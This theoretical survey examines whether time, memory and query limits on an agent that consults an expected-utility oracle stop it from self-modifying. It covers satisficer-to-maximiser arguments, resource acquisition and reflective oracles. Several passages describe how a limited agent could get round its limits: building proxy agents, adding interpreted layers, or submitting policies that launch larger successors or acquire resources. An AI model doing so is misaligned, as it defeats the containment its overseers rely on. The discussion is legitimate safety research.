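# Resource-limited agents with expected-utility oracles, and whether the limits prevent self-modification

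## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A resource-limited agent with an expected-utility oracle is a theoretical design for an artificial agent. In this field, an agent is any system that receives observations and chooses actions. The design combines a small program that runs under fixed limits on time and memory with an oracle, a black box that scores any plan the program submits. The score is the plan's expected utility, meaning how good its results would be on average.

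The design responds to the worry that an agent able to rewrite its own code, or build other agents to act for it, may become stronger and less predictable than its designers intended. Under the design, the agent hands over to a successor that has little computing power and, supposedly, little need for more. This relies on two inferences that are open to doubt. The first is that the successor would gain nothing by making itself cleverer, because it can look up the value of any plan without computing it. The second is that the successor could not do anything very elaborate, because it is small and slow.

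The proposal is a reconstruction from several authors' work, and no single text states all of it. The closest is *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, a 2015 forum essay. In it, a main AI composes plans for a task, such as collecting 10,080 paperclips, while a separate AI with unlimited resources predicts each plan's chance of success. The main AI's utility function penalises time spent finding a plan with a 90% chance of success, so it would skip self-improvements unless they really helped. The essay's author was particularly worried that the main AI might submit, as its plan, a slightly altered copy of its own source code without the resource constraint.

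That scheme puts the limit inside the utility function, as a penalty for the AI to keep low, whereas the successor in the proposal runs on a machine that stops when it reaches the limit. The scheme also has no parent agent. A precedent for the parent agent is Armstrong's *Creating a satisficer* (2015), which describes one agent that designs a new agent and another, with partly opposed goals, that may veto the design. A comment on Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) describes a search with a fixed budget, which stops after N steps and keeps the best value it has found.

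### The proposal as a sketch

A parent agent installs a successor, S, on a machine that runs for at most t steps and holds at most m bits of memory. S may query an oracle, O, up to N times. In each query, S submits a policy π, and O returns the policy's expected utility, V(π). When the budget runs out, S carries out the policy with the highest expected utility among those it has submitted. A stronger oracle could also take a partially written policy and return the highest expected utility that any completion of it would reach.

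The simplest version of S needs to remember only the best policy so far, its score, and the policy now under test. The limits t and m apply to S but not to O, although a single answer from O may require solving a prediction problem far beyond any real machine. S only decides which policies to submit to O.

*Utility* is a number that measures how good a complete course of events is. If a delivery firm cares only about punctuality, a day on which four parcels in five arrive on time might have a utility of 0.8. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines utility on whole histories of the world. It treats utility as external to the agent, as part of the problem the designer wants to solve, so the agent's program need not contain it. Likewise, S can do its job without representing punctuality, as long as O's scores reflect it.

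*Expected utility* is the average of utility over the ways the world might be, weighted by their probabilities:

V(π) = Σ p(E) · U(π, E)

Here p(E) is the probability of environment E, and U(π, E) is the utility of the history that policy π produces in it. If utility is the fraction of parcels delivered on time, and dry and wet weather are equally likely, a plan that delivers 90% on time in dry weather and 60% in wet weather has an expected utility of 0.75. Expected utility is not always defined. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) considers an agent whose hypotheses about its environment include all computable functions. If utility has no upper or lower bound, then on certain assumptions, one of which the paper describes as perhaps "not-so-plausible", the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so O would have no number to return. A utility that always lies between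 0 and 1 avoids this problem.

A *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does after every possible history of observations. "Take the ring road now" is an action, whereas "take the ring road after any report of a jam, and otherwise drive through the centre" is a policy. O therefore scores plans that cover every contingency, including those that S has never examined.

A *successor* is the agent that acts after a parent has rewritten itself or built a replacement, as when version 1 of a dispatch program writes version 2 and hands over the depot. *Self-modification* occurs when an agent changes its own program, goals or resources, for example by lifting its own memory cap. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) treats the two together. At each step, Hibbard's agent outputs an action and the agent that will make the next choice. An agent that doesn't modify itself keeps naming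 itself as the next agent, and naming any other agent amounts to choosing a successor.

### Two meanings of "oracle"

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary black box that a computer can consult to answer any question of a fixed kind in a single step. The usual example is a halting oracle, which reports whether any given program will ever stop. No ordinary program can do this in every case. Theorists use oracles to study what would follow if such answers were available, and don't plan to build them.

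Writers on AI safety also use "oracle" for an AI that somebody might build to answer questions and take no other action. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* takes this usage from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and gives two attractions of such an AI. Its designers can easily confine it, and for some problems they can check an answer with far less work than finding it would take.

O is a black box of the kind computability theorists use. Its answers are correct by definition, it has no goals, and consulting it uses no resources. The predictor in *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, by contrast, is a question-answering AI. A commenter objected that a system whose goal is to predict as accurately as possible would do best to take over the world and use all computing power for the prediction. The essay's author replied that prediction algorithms are not agents and do not behave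 that way. We can reason about O without settling that dispute, but it matters once someone tries to replace O with a working system. A safety result about S then applies only to the extent that the replacement behaves like O.

The oracle O, though imaginary, still needs careful definition, because S may ask it about a policy of building another agent that might also consult O. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) warn that when an agent reasons about its own behaviour, or about a more powerful variant of itself, the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems become relevant, and too strong a method of reasoning quickly produces contradictions.

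### Limits for performance and limits for safety

AI theorists studied limited agents long before anyone proposed limits as a safeguard. Russell and Subramanian start from the perfectly rational agent, which at every instant takes the action with the highest expected utility. No such agent exists in any non-trivial environment, because computing the best action takes time. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game will find the right move, but it may need 10^50 times longer than the clock allows.

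Their alternative is *bounded optimality*, in which they look for the best program a given machine can run instead of the best action. A machine M can run only a finite number of programs. Each program produces some behaviour on M, including delays, and so has an expected utility. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest expected utility. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has about 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected score in tournament chess, even if nobody can identify it.

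Their smaller example shows how the best program depends on the deadline. A machine can run any of three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and yield decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The best program runs the 5-second procedure if the deadline is 6 seconds, and the 7-second procedure if it is 8 seconds.

In all of these cases, the hardware sets the limit, and the designer tries to get as much out of the hardware as possible. A limit imposed for safety instead withholds resources that the designer could have supplied. *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans*, a 2025 forum post, proposes a limit purely for safety. It roughly calculates that 64 KiB of total storage is certainly too little for an AI to gain independence, and that 2 MiB very probably is too. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* makes the milder point that an AI with a limited task does not need to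 be as powerful as possible, so its designers have room to limit it.

Both ideas apply to S. The parent may set t, m and N for safety, then look for the program that performs best within those limits. If the parent is good at maximising expected utility, S will be about as effective as a program of its size can be, and so more capable and less harmless than the word "limited" suggests. Bounded optimality also gives no reason to rule out self-modification. Russell and Subramanian expected that a learning agent whose program is too small to settle into one lasting configuration would have to "rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete".

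### The agent without limits

The standard model of an agent with no such limits is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains how it works. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computable environment that fits its history and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit in the program describing it, so simpler environments count for more. It then looks ahead through all possible sequences of actions and observations, assuming it will also choose well at every later step, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes this as planning by comprehensive search. No computer can carry it out. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, gives AIXI infinite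 computing power and a halting oracle, and *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) notes that models of this type usually assume a perfect memory as well. AIXI is also separate from the environment it acts on, so it does not need to represent itself as a machine that something could alter. Even a finite version takes a lot of computation. A commenter on *World-models containing self-models* estimates that an agent which tries every hypothesis of up to l bits, for up to t steps each, needs about 2^l × t steps.

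Hibbard proved that an agent with enough resources has no reason to modify itself if three conditions hold. The environment can interact with the agent only through the agent's observations and actions; the agent can compute the value of every action and successor and pick the best; and it switches to a different successor only for a strict improvement. Such an agent always chooses itself as its successor. Hibbard argues, however, that an agent that takes its own limits into account will act to get more resources for observing, acting and computing, because they would help it maximise its utility.

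The oracle gives S only part of the unlimited agent's advantage without the size. Hibbard's agent can evaluate any successor and search through all of them for the best. O evaluates successors for S, but S still has to search for them with t, m and N. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, 2025) studies the wider problem of which properties of an expected-utility maximiser persist when it can change itself. The property that has to persist in S is its small size.

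### The delivery example

Suppose S schedules deliveries for a depot. The utility of a day is the fraction of parcels that arrive on time. A policy is a string of 100 bits, and the query budget N is 1,000.

Such a string could be a table. Each morning the depot receives one of 25 possible reports on weather and traffic, and the table uses four bits per report to select one of 16 route plans, for 100 bits in all. The string could also be a short program for the depot's computer, in which case the policy might also hire vans, send messages or start other software. Either way, there are 2^100 possible strings, about 1.3 × 10^30. S writes out one string at a time, receives a score such as 0.75, and keeps the string if its score is the best so far. After 1,000 answers, it puts the best string into operation. Its time limit allows little more than this, and its memory holds a couple of strings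 and their scores.

On the table reading, a policy can only send vans along routes. On the program reading, one of the strings may start a larger scheduler and give it control of the depot. O would score that string like any other, and would score it highly if the larger scheduler delivered more parcels on time.

It is therefore uncertain whether S loses its reason to self-modify. S no longer needs more computing power to learn what a policy is worth, but it might still want more to find better policies to ask about. Giving S a less ambitious goal may not remove the motive either. Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that an agent content with any policy above a set threshold can often reach the threshold most easily by turning itself into an expected-utility maximiser. It is just as uncertain whether t, m and N restrict what S chooses or only how it chooses.

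## Why an agent would rewrite itself or build a stronger successor

An agent has a motive to modify itself if some modification would raise the expected utility it uses to choose actions. Most goals seem to give an agent such a motive. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient or learns faster, it will play better in every later game, so few other actions could do as much for its goal.

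Omohundro doubts that barriers would stop a robot from modifying itself. Its designers could deny it access to its own machine code, or give it an aversion to changing that code, but a sufficiently intelligent robot would look for a way around these barriers. It might build proxy agents to do the computations it cannot do itself, or add an interpreted layer on top of its program and rewrite only that layer. The limits on S are similar barriers. S is probably not clever enough to devise a way around them, but it only has to submit a string that contains one.

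Self-modification also carries a risk for the agent. If a change slightly altered the robot's goals, it would spoil everything the robot did afterwards, judged by its present goals. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a similar risk would deter most AIs from improving themselves. For example, if an AI that makes paperclips builds a stronger AI to collect steel, the stronger AI may dismantle the hardware that the first one runs on. Giving both the same goal may not help, because if each AI's goal counts only the paperclips it makes itself, the two will compete for resources. Salib expects AIs to recognise this danger before they can align a stronger system with their own goals, and to put off self-improvement until they can.

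### The satisficer argument

Armstrong's argument concerns satisficers, which are agents that accept any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives an example in which utility is the number of paperclips and the threshold is 9, so an agent that is 90% sure it has built ten has met the threshold. This design is attractive because the agent should then stop, whereas a maximiser would keep making paperclips.

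The argument against it starts from an inequality, in which E stands for the expected value:

E(U, given that an agent maximising U exists) ≥ E(U, given that an agent satisficing U exists)

A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so an otherwise equivalent satisficer has lower expected utility whenever it decides differently. Armstrong allows an exception for worlds in which other agents penalise maximisers for being maximisers.

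The next premise is that a satisficer with a strategy for reaching its threshold can always turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser carry out the strategy. The last premise is that if the strategy is complicated and the transformation is simple, as Armstrong expects it to be for a self-improving agent, then the transformation is the easier way to reach the threshold. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers have found an exceedingly good way to ban the transformation.

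The inequality on its own shows only that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer. One commenter asked why an agent already above its threshold would bother. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser meets the threshold by itself, while staying a satisficer might not. The motive therefore depends on the premise about effort. Another commenter challenged that premise by defining a satisficer as an agent that counts the effort of its own calculations. Such an agent values p − c, where p is the number of paperclips and c is the effort of finding out how to make them, so it has a reason to avoid becoming a maximiser that ignores c. This changes the definition, but it shows that the argument works only if self-transformation takes little effort compared with the ordinary ways of doing the job.

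### The game show

A commenter called BruceyB described a case where rewriting itself is the only way for an agent to reach its threshold. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, but gives it 10 instead if it refuses.

Before the toss, the satisficer predicts that if it wins, it will accept the 9 paperclips, because they meet its target. Its expected utility is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below the target. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and take the 10, for an expected utility of ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets the target. The satisficer therefore has a reason to become a maximiser before the toss.

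The example assumes that the satisficer takes the first acceptable offer. Both prizes are acceptable by Armstrong's definition, so it might instead refuse. But if it tossed another coin to choose between them, its expected utility would still be only 8.75, so it has to be certain of refusing.

Another commenter on Armstrong's post objected that the example shifts between two definitions of "satisficer", both of which Armstrong had used. The first is a threshold agent, which is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level. The second is a capped maximiser, whose utility stops rising at that level. The commenter argued that neither would see a need to rewrite itself, because a threshold agent would value the game at 9 and be content to play it, while a capped maximiser would value 9 paperclips and 10 equally. According to the commenter, the contestant in the example behaves like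 a threshold agent before the toss and like a capped maximiser after it.

The objection is right about the capped maximiser, whose expected utility is 8.5 with or without the rewrite, but it is less convincing about the threshold agent. The game is worth 9 only to a contestant that will refuse the first prize, and an agent that applies its threshold again at each step has no reason to refuse it. This problem comes from judging one step at a time, and it can arise without any change of definition.

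The two definitions lead to different behaviour elsewhere. A threshold agent would accept a 10^−100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, because the expected number is 10. A capped maximiser would turn this gamble down and make 9 paperclips. Another commenter therefore wanted to build the satisficing into the utility function, so that the agent would have no motive to become an uncapped maximiser. Armstrong replied that the disagreement was only linguistic, since one kind of satisficer tends to become a maximiser and the other kind already is one.

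Giving a maximiser a capped goal does not obviously make it safer. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent will keep acquiring resources for more checks as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

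S avoids the contestant's difficulty because it chooses complete policies. It could submit the string "Refuse the first prize, then take the second", which O would score at 9. Commenters made a similar point about updateless decision theory, under which an agent picks its whole policy in advance. Armstrong accepted this point, and added that such a satisficer would behave like a maximiser in many situations anyway. A satisficer with limited reasoning power might still rewrite itself in case it couldn't work out all the right strategies beforehand.

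### What a threshold leaves open

In March 2015 Armstrong wrote that the real problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. We imagine that a satisficer will do the minimum required to reach its goal, but the definition doesn't specify what that minimum is.

Armstrong's example is an agent that needs an expected utility of only 0.5 and can reach it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could press the button and do nothing else. It could also turn itself into a maximiser of its own utility function, since a maximiser would press the button too. It could become a maximiser of almost any other function v, because either maximising or minimising v is usually compatible with pressing the button. It could send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. The agent's definition permits all of these because they all meet the threshold.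 If the designers want the agent to have little impact, they have to specify that separately.

This claim is weaker than the one in the 2011 title, but better supported. The claim is only that nothing rules out a satisficer becoming a maximiser, and it doesn't depend on how easy self-transformation is. What the agent does will depend on details of its program, such as the order in which it considers its options.

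The same point applies to S. As sketched, S keeps the best policy it has found, but a more cautious designer might have it stop at the first policy that scores 0.9 or more. That would probably save queries, but it would not restrict what the accepted policy does at the depot. If the first policy to reach 0.9 started a much larger scheduler, S would still put that policy into operation.

### Agents that do not become maximisers

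Theorists call an agent *reflectively consistent* if it never prefers to turn itself into a different kind of agent, and *reflectively stable* if it also builds no successors or subagents of a different kind. Satisficers are neither. Armstrong found, however, that some agents able to modify themselves will not end up as maximisers.

*Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) describes agents that maximise f(E(U)), where f rises over some values of expected utility and falls over others. A satisficer also fits this formula, with an f that is 0 below the threshold and 1 from the threshold upwards. Because that f never falls, the satisficer can accept whichever of two policies a maximiser would prefer. If f falls again at higher values, the maximiser's choice may be unacceptable.

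In Armstrong's example, f is 1 when expected utility lies between 4 and 6, and 0 otherwise. There are three actions, which yield utilities of 0, 5 and 10. A random draw removes one of them, and the agent chooses between the two that are left. There are three possible pairs and two choices from each, which makes eight policies without randomisation:

| Choice from 0 and 5 | Choice from 5 and 10 | Choice from 0 and 10 | Expected utility |
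|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 |

Only the two policies worth 5 fall within the range, and both are circular. One of them takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. No maximiser would have these preferences, because any utility function puts the actions in order. Omohundro argues that a self-improving system would have an incentive to remove circular preferences, since they lead it to waste resources. But this agent needs them to reach its target without randomising.

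The agent can also choose at random between whichever two actions remain, which again gives an expected utility of 5. A maximiser would accept a random choice only if it were indifferent among all the actions, in which case it would also accept every policy in the table.

With these numbers, the agent has no need to rewrite itself. It can wait for the draw, take 5 whenever 5 is available, and toss a coin between 0 and 10 when it isn't. With utilities of 0, 4 and 11, the circular policies are still worth 5 before the draw. But if the draw removes 11, the agent has to choose between 0 and 4, and its expected utility can't exceed 4. The safest course is to turn itself, before the draw, into an agent that will follow a circular policy or choose at random without consulting the target again. A commenter on the 2017 post calls the design "highly unstable" and expects it to turn into something else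 very quickly. The example refutes the claim that every agent becomes a maximiser, but it doesn't support the idea that such agents would not modify themselves.

A *doubly bounded satisficer*, another of Armstrong's designs, has the same structure. It accepts any policy whose expected utility lies between a lower and an upper bound. Suppose it receives two random numbers between 0 and 1, must pick one as its utility, and has a narrow target range around ½. Always picking the larger number gives an average of ⅔ and always picking the smaller gives ⅓, so both policies fall outside the range. Picking at random gives an average of ½, which is within it.

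The upper bound excludes the most extreme policies, which seems useful for safety, but it does not exclude lotteries over them. If the depot's target were an expected utility between 0.7 and 0.8, it would have to accept a policy with a 75% chance of handing the city's roads to a scheduler that delivered every parcel on time and a 25% chance of delivering nothing.

### Agents short of computing power

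None of these arguments depends on how well the agent can calculate. Hibbard's does, and it is the one that the oracle might answer.

Hibbard (2014), in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, points out that the computation needed to find the best model of the environment grows exponentially with the length of the agent's history. To value a possible future, the agent must also work through every later action and observation. An agent with limited resources has to approximate. More computing power would improve its approximations, so Hibbard expects the agent to seek more.

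However, the agent cannot find out exactly what more computing power is worth, because it would have to compute what it would decide if it had more, and it lacks the power to do that. It cannot run the larger computation slowly either, because the environment would change before the computation finished.

Hibbard's solution is for the agent to learn from its own record. At time t, it looks back at each earlier step i and calculates how well things have gone since:

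value(i) = [Σ γ^(j−i) · u(h_j)] / [1 − γ^(t−i+1)], summed over j from i to t

Here u(h_j) is the utility of the history up to step j, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utilities count for less. The denominator makes short records comparable with long ones. With γ = 0.5, a depot whose utility stays at 0.8 gets a value of 1.6 whether its record covers two days or two hundred. The agent adds these values to its observations and learns to predict them from its actions. If its deliveries improved each time it bought memory, it will predict a gain from buying more.

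A rough pattern may be enough for an agent to predict the benefit of improving itself. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) cites a study of chess programs that found an approximate relation between a program's rating and its search depth. An agent that knows such a relation can predict how well an improved program will play before building it. The agent can also learn from improvements it observes in other agents. It can therefore have a motive to acquire computing power without knowing what it would do with that power.

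Competition strengthens an agent's motive to rewrite itself or build a stronger successor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes a game in which two players each lay down a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player with enough resources to model a deterministic opponent can predict every move and always win. In Hibbard's software experiments, each player learned its opponent's behaviour with a lookup table that grew when the player won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually took all the resources and the other could never recover. The contest became stable when the players made random moves more often.

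### What the oracle changes

The case for the proposal is that O supplies the evaluations a limited agent lacks, which removes the motive Hibbard describes. Suppose S had no oracle and estimated the value of each delivery policy by simulating 100 days. If the daily fraction of parcels arriving on time has a standard deviation of 0.15, each estimate has a standard error of 0.015, too large for S to reliably tell a policy worth 0.77 from one worth 0.75. Simulating 10,000 days would reduce the standard error to 0.0015 but take 100 times as much computation, so S would benefit from a bigger machine. O returns the exact values, 0.77 and 0.75, which no machine could improve on.

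Bostrom gives the idea some independent support. He argues that intelligence is useful for many goals, but that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence and be indifferent to it. If intelligence takes resources to acquire or maintain, the agent may prefer to have less. Bostrom compares such an agent to the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. S has the most reliable adviser possible, so if it also follows Hibbard's rule of switching only for a strict improvement, it will not acquire computing power merely to evaluate policies.

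This part of the case seems sound, but it covers only judging policies. Something still has to carry out the chosen policy. If the policy is a table, that takes almost no computing, since the depot only looks up the morning's report. If the policy is a program, it may have to replan a hundred routes as the traffic changes, which it would do better on a faster machine. A policy that began by buying the machine could then outscore any that did not, and O would report this correctly.

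The oracle also removes the deterrent Salib relies on. An ordinary agent hesitates to build a stronger successor because it can't tell whether the successor will share its goals. O's score already accounts for that risk. Policies that install reliable successors score higher than policies that install unreliable ones, so S can choose between them without understanding how the successors work. O evaluates each successor's consequences using the original utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found the ability to self-modify harmless under those conditions, but their result concerns whether the agent keeps to its goals and doesn't make a powerful successor less likely.

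### The motives that remain

S never considers whether to change itself, so any remaining motive for self-modification must come from the scores of the strings it submits. S would have such a motive if a policy that starts a second, larger copy of S scored higher than the policies that don't.

One reason S might rewrite itself or build a stronger successor is to search more strings. S can test only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and a copy with a larger query budget could test many more. The value of an extra query depends on how S searches and on whether O can also score partly written policies. If O can, S needs to search much less, so this motive is much weaker.

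Speed is another reason. S has to write out its candidates before it can act, and parcels may be late by the time it finishes. A faster machine would help even if O gave the same answers. Bostrom likewise expects software agents to value algorithms that run faster on the hardware they have.

The oracle does least to remove the agent's reasons to seek influence over the world. Knowing that a plan is worth 0.75 doesn't give the depot any more vans. A policy of acquiring vans, money or priority at junctions may be worth 0.95, and if so, O will return that value. A competing firm that can predict the depot's routes may be able to exploit them, so the depot could gain from extra vans or less predictable plans. Like the agent with its 32 paperclips, the depot could also use spare resources for sensors and backup vehicles, each of which would make late parcels slightly less likely.

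The strength of this motive depends on the agent's surroundings. Bostrom notes that agents without an easy way to acquire resources, or to turn them into something useful, may find that it isn't worth trying. A depot whose policies can only select from 16 route plans is in that position, but one whose policies are programs with access to a bank account and the internet probably isn't.

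## What an expected-utility oracle is and whether one can exist

The case for the proposal depends on which questions O can answer. O must also give correct answers about policies that may consult O, and it isn't obvious that any black box could do this.

### Three kinds of question

A *value query* names one complete policy, π, and O returns its expected utility, V(π). A *comparison* names two complete policies, and O returns the one with the higher expected utility, or either of them if they are equal. A *best-completion query* names a partly specified policy, s, and O returns

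B(s) = max V(π), over all complete policies π that agree with s

Suppose policies are two-bit strings, and 00, 01, 10 and 11 have expected utilities of 0.60, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.40. A value query about 10 returns 0.70. A comparison of 10 with 00 returns 10. A best-completion query about strings that begin with 0 returns 0.75.

Two value queries are enough to make any comparison, and a best-completion query about a finished string is a value query. A comparison gives S less information than a value query because it doesn't show how much better the winner is or whether its value reaches a threshold such as 0.9.

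Best-completion queries are far more powerful than the others. S can use them to write the best string one bit at a time, asking about both possible next bits and keeping the better one, which takes at most 200 questions for a 100-bit string. The theory of AIXI already contains a query of this kind. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines the value of an action on the assumption that the agent acts optimally from then on. A small program that asked O for the value of each available action at every step, and took the best one, would therefore behave exactly like AIXI. Limits on its time and memory would not change its choices, as long as it had room to write down the questions.

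### What an answer depends on

O can return a number only after someone has specified a utility function, a prior (the probability of each possible environment before any observations), and a rule for answering "what if" questions about policies that S will never adopt.

Changing the prior can reverse the ranking of two plans. The weather-dependent delivery plan from the earlier example is worth 0.75 when dry and wet days are equally likely, so it beats a plan that delivers 70% of parcels on time in any weather. If four days in five are wet, it is worth only 0.66 and ranks below the other plan. AIXI's prior favours environments with short programs, and a program that is short on one computer may be long on another, so the prior depends on the choice of reference computer.

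Fixing the rewards and the prior can still leave more than one way to take the average. Leike and Hutter describe an environment where one action earns a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while the other earns a tiny reward and then nothing more, forever. The original definition of value for AIXI with an infinite horizon counts only the rewards in histories that never end, so it gives the large reward a value of 0 and the agent takes the tiny one. Leike and Hutter prefer a definition that counts every reward the agent receives, which leads the agent to take the large one.

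The "what if" rule matters because most of the policies that S submits will never run. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would cause. The agent there considers what would happen if each action in turn replaced the output signal of its decision-making component. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that follow evidential decision theory, meaning they pick the action that would be the best news to learn they had taken. The two theories disagree when identical copies of an agent play against each other.

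Suppose two depots share the same roads, and an identical copy of S runs each one. Each depot can send its vans out at rush hour or stagger them. If both stagger, each has a utility of 0.8, and if both choose rush hour, each has 0.6. If only one chooses rush hour, it gets 0.9 and the other gets 0.5. Under the causal rule, rush hour scores 0.1 more than staggering, whatever the other depot does. Under the evidential rule, each choice counts as evidence that the copy will choose the same, so staggering scores 0.8 and rush hour 0.6. O's answers are "correct by definition" only once the designers have chosen one of these rules.

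### How hard the answers are to compute

Leike and Hutter measure how uncomputable AIXI is. A function is *limit computable* if some program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right value. Anyone running the program can stop at any time and take the latest guess, but can't tell how close it is. They think any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything harder.

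AIXI is not computable. Suppose that some program did compute its actions. A computable environment could then run that program to predict every action, giving reward 0 as long as the agent acts as predicted and reward 1 at every step after the agent first deviates. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, so its expected reward falls towards 0. But this environment is among AIXI's hypotheses, with some fixed prior weight w, so deviating has an expected value of at least w. Once the expected reward falls below w, the optimal action is to deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes optimal actions.

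By default, AIXI is not even limit computable. One reason is that it may have to determine whether two actions have exactly equal value, which is harder than finding the better of two unequal ones. The other is that its definition of value counts only endless histories. Leike and Hutter avoid both problems by accepting any policy whose value is within a small margin of the best and by counting every reward. The resulting agent is limit computable. If the agent knows its environment, and the environment is computable and never ends, an ordinary program can find a nearly optimal policy. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the breadth of AIXI's prior, and an oracle for one well-understood depot would need much less computational power.

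The oracle could still need more time or memory than any real machine has. Leike and Hutter report earlier results on planning among a finite number of known states. If the agent can see which state it is in, planning time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the agent sees only part of the state, as when the depot receives a traffic report but can't see the roads, deciding whether any policy has an expected value above a given threshold is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. All known methods for such problems can take exponential time. The problem is just as hard when the agent's actions only gather information and never change the hidden state.

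That threshold question is whether a good policy exists, so it is a yes-or-no form of a best-completion query about a blank policy. Planning research treats judging a given policy as a separate problem. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) defines *plan evaluation* as deciding whether a given plan reaches its goal with at least a certain probability, and *plan existence* as deciding whether any plan of a suitable size and form does.

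*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* found that if plan evaluation is complete for some class of problems, C, plan existence is typically complete for the class NP^C. NP^C contains the problems that a machine could solve quickly if it could guess a solution and check it with an oracle for C. Value queries let S check its guesses but don't give it the ability to guess well, while best-completion queries remove the need to guess.

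Restricting the size or form of plans can make the existence problem easier or harder, so a policy limited to 100 bits is not always easier to find than an unrestricted one. Restricting plans to a modest size makes the problem easier when a short description generates a huge number of states. But when the description lists every state, restricting the form of the plan makes the problem harder, because a plan much smaller than its environment often can't exploit the environment's structure.

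### A policy that contradicts the oracle

So far O is well defined, even though it might be impossible to build. That changes when policies can query O. Suppose S submits a program that asks O for this program's expected utility, delivers nothing if the answer is above 0.5, and otherwise uses a route plan worth 0.9. A program can ask about itself because a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to write programs that have access to their own code.

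If O returns any number above 0.5, the program delivers nothing and its true value is 0. If O returns 0.5 or less, the true value is 0.9, so O has no correct number to return. The problem doesn't arise if every policy is a table and nothing else at the depot or in its environment consults O. But the proposal requires scores for policies that build successors, and those successors may have access to O.

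A more powerful oracle of the ordinary kind doesn't help. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that a machine with a halting oracle can predict ordinary machines but cannot, in general, predict other machines with the same oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the same obstacle for predictors that learn by weighing a large class of hypotheses. For any deterministic oracle, the best predictor over the corresponding class makes forecasts that the oracle is too weak to compute. A stronger oracle can compute those forecasts, but its corresponding class is larger, and it cannot compute the forecasts of the best predictor over that class.

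### How a reflective oracle avoids the contradiction

Fallenstein and colleagues solve the problem by changing both the question and the permitted answers. Their *reflective oracle* takes a machine, M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a probability, p. The question is whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. M may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if M's probability of outputting 1 is greater than p and no if it is less than p, but may answer at random if the two are equal.

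One example is a machine that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. It outputs 1 exactly when the oracle answers no, so if the oracle answers yes with probability x, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

- If 1 − x is greater than ½, the oracle must always answer yes. Then x is 1 and 1 − x is 0, which is a contradiction.
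- If 1 − x is less than ½, the oracle must always answer no. Then x is 0 and 1 − x is 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − x is exactly ½, the oracle may answer at random, and answering yes half the time gives x = ½, as required.

The same method works for the depot's contrary program, once its query is only whether the program's expected utility is above 0.5. If the oracle returns yes with probability x, the program delivers nothing with probability x and uses the good route plan otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.9 × (1 − x). This equals 0.5 when x is 4/9, so an oracle that returns yes with that probability satisfies its rules.

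With a reflective oracle, S can no longer look up an exact value. It can ask whether a policy is worth more than 0.5, then more than 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so seven questions locate the value to within 0.01. The range still closes in on the correct value if a question happens to name that value exactly and the oracle answers at random. In S's sketch, a single query returns a score, so a reflective oracle uses up the budget faster.

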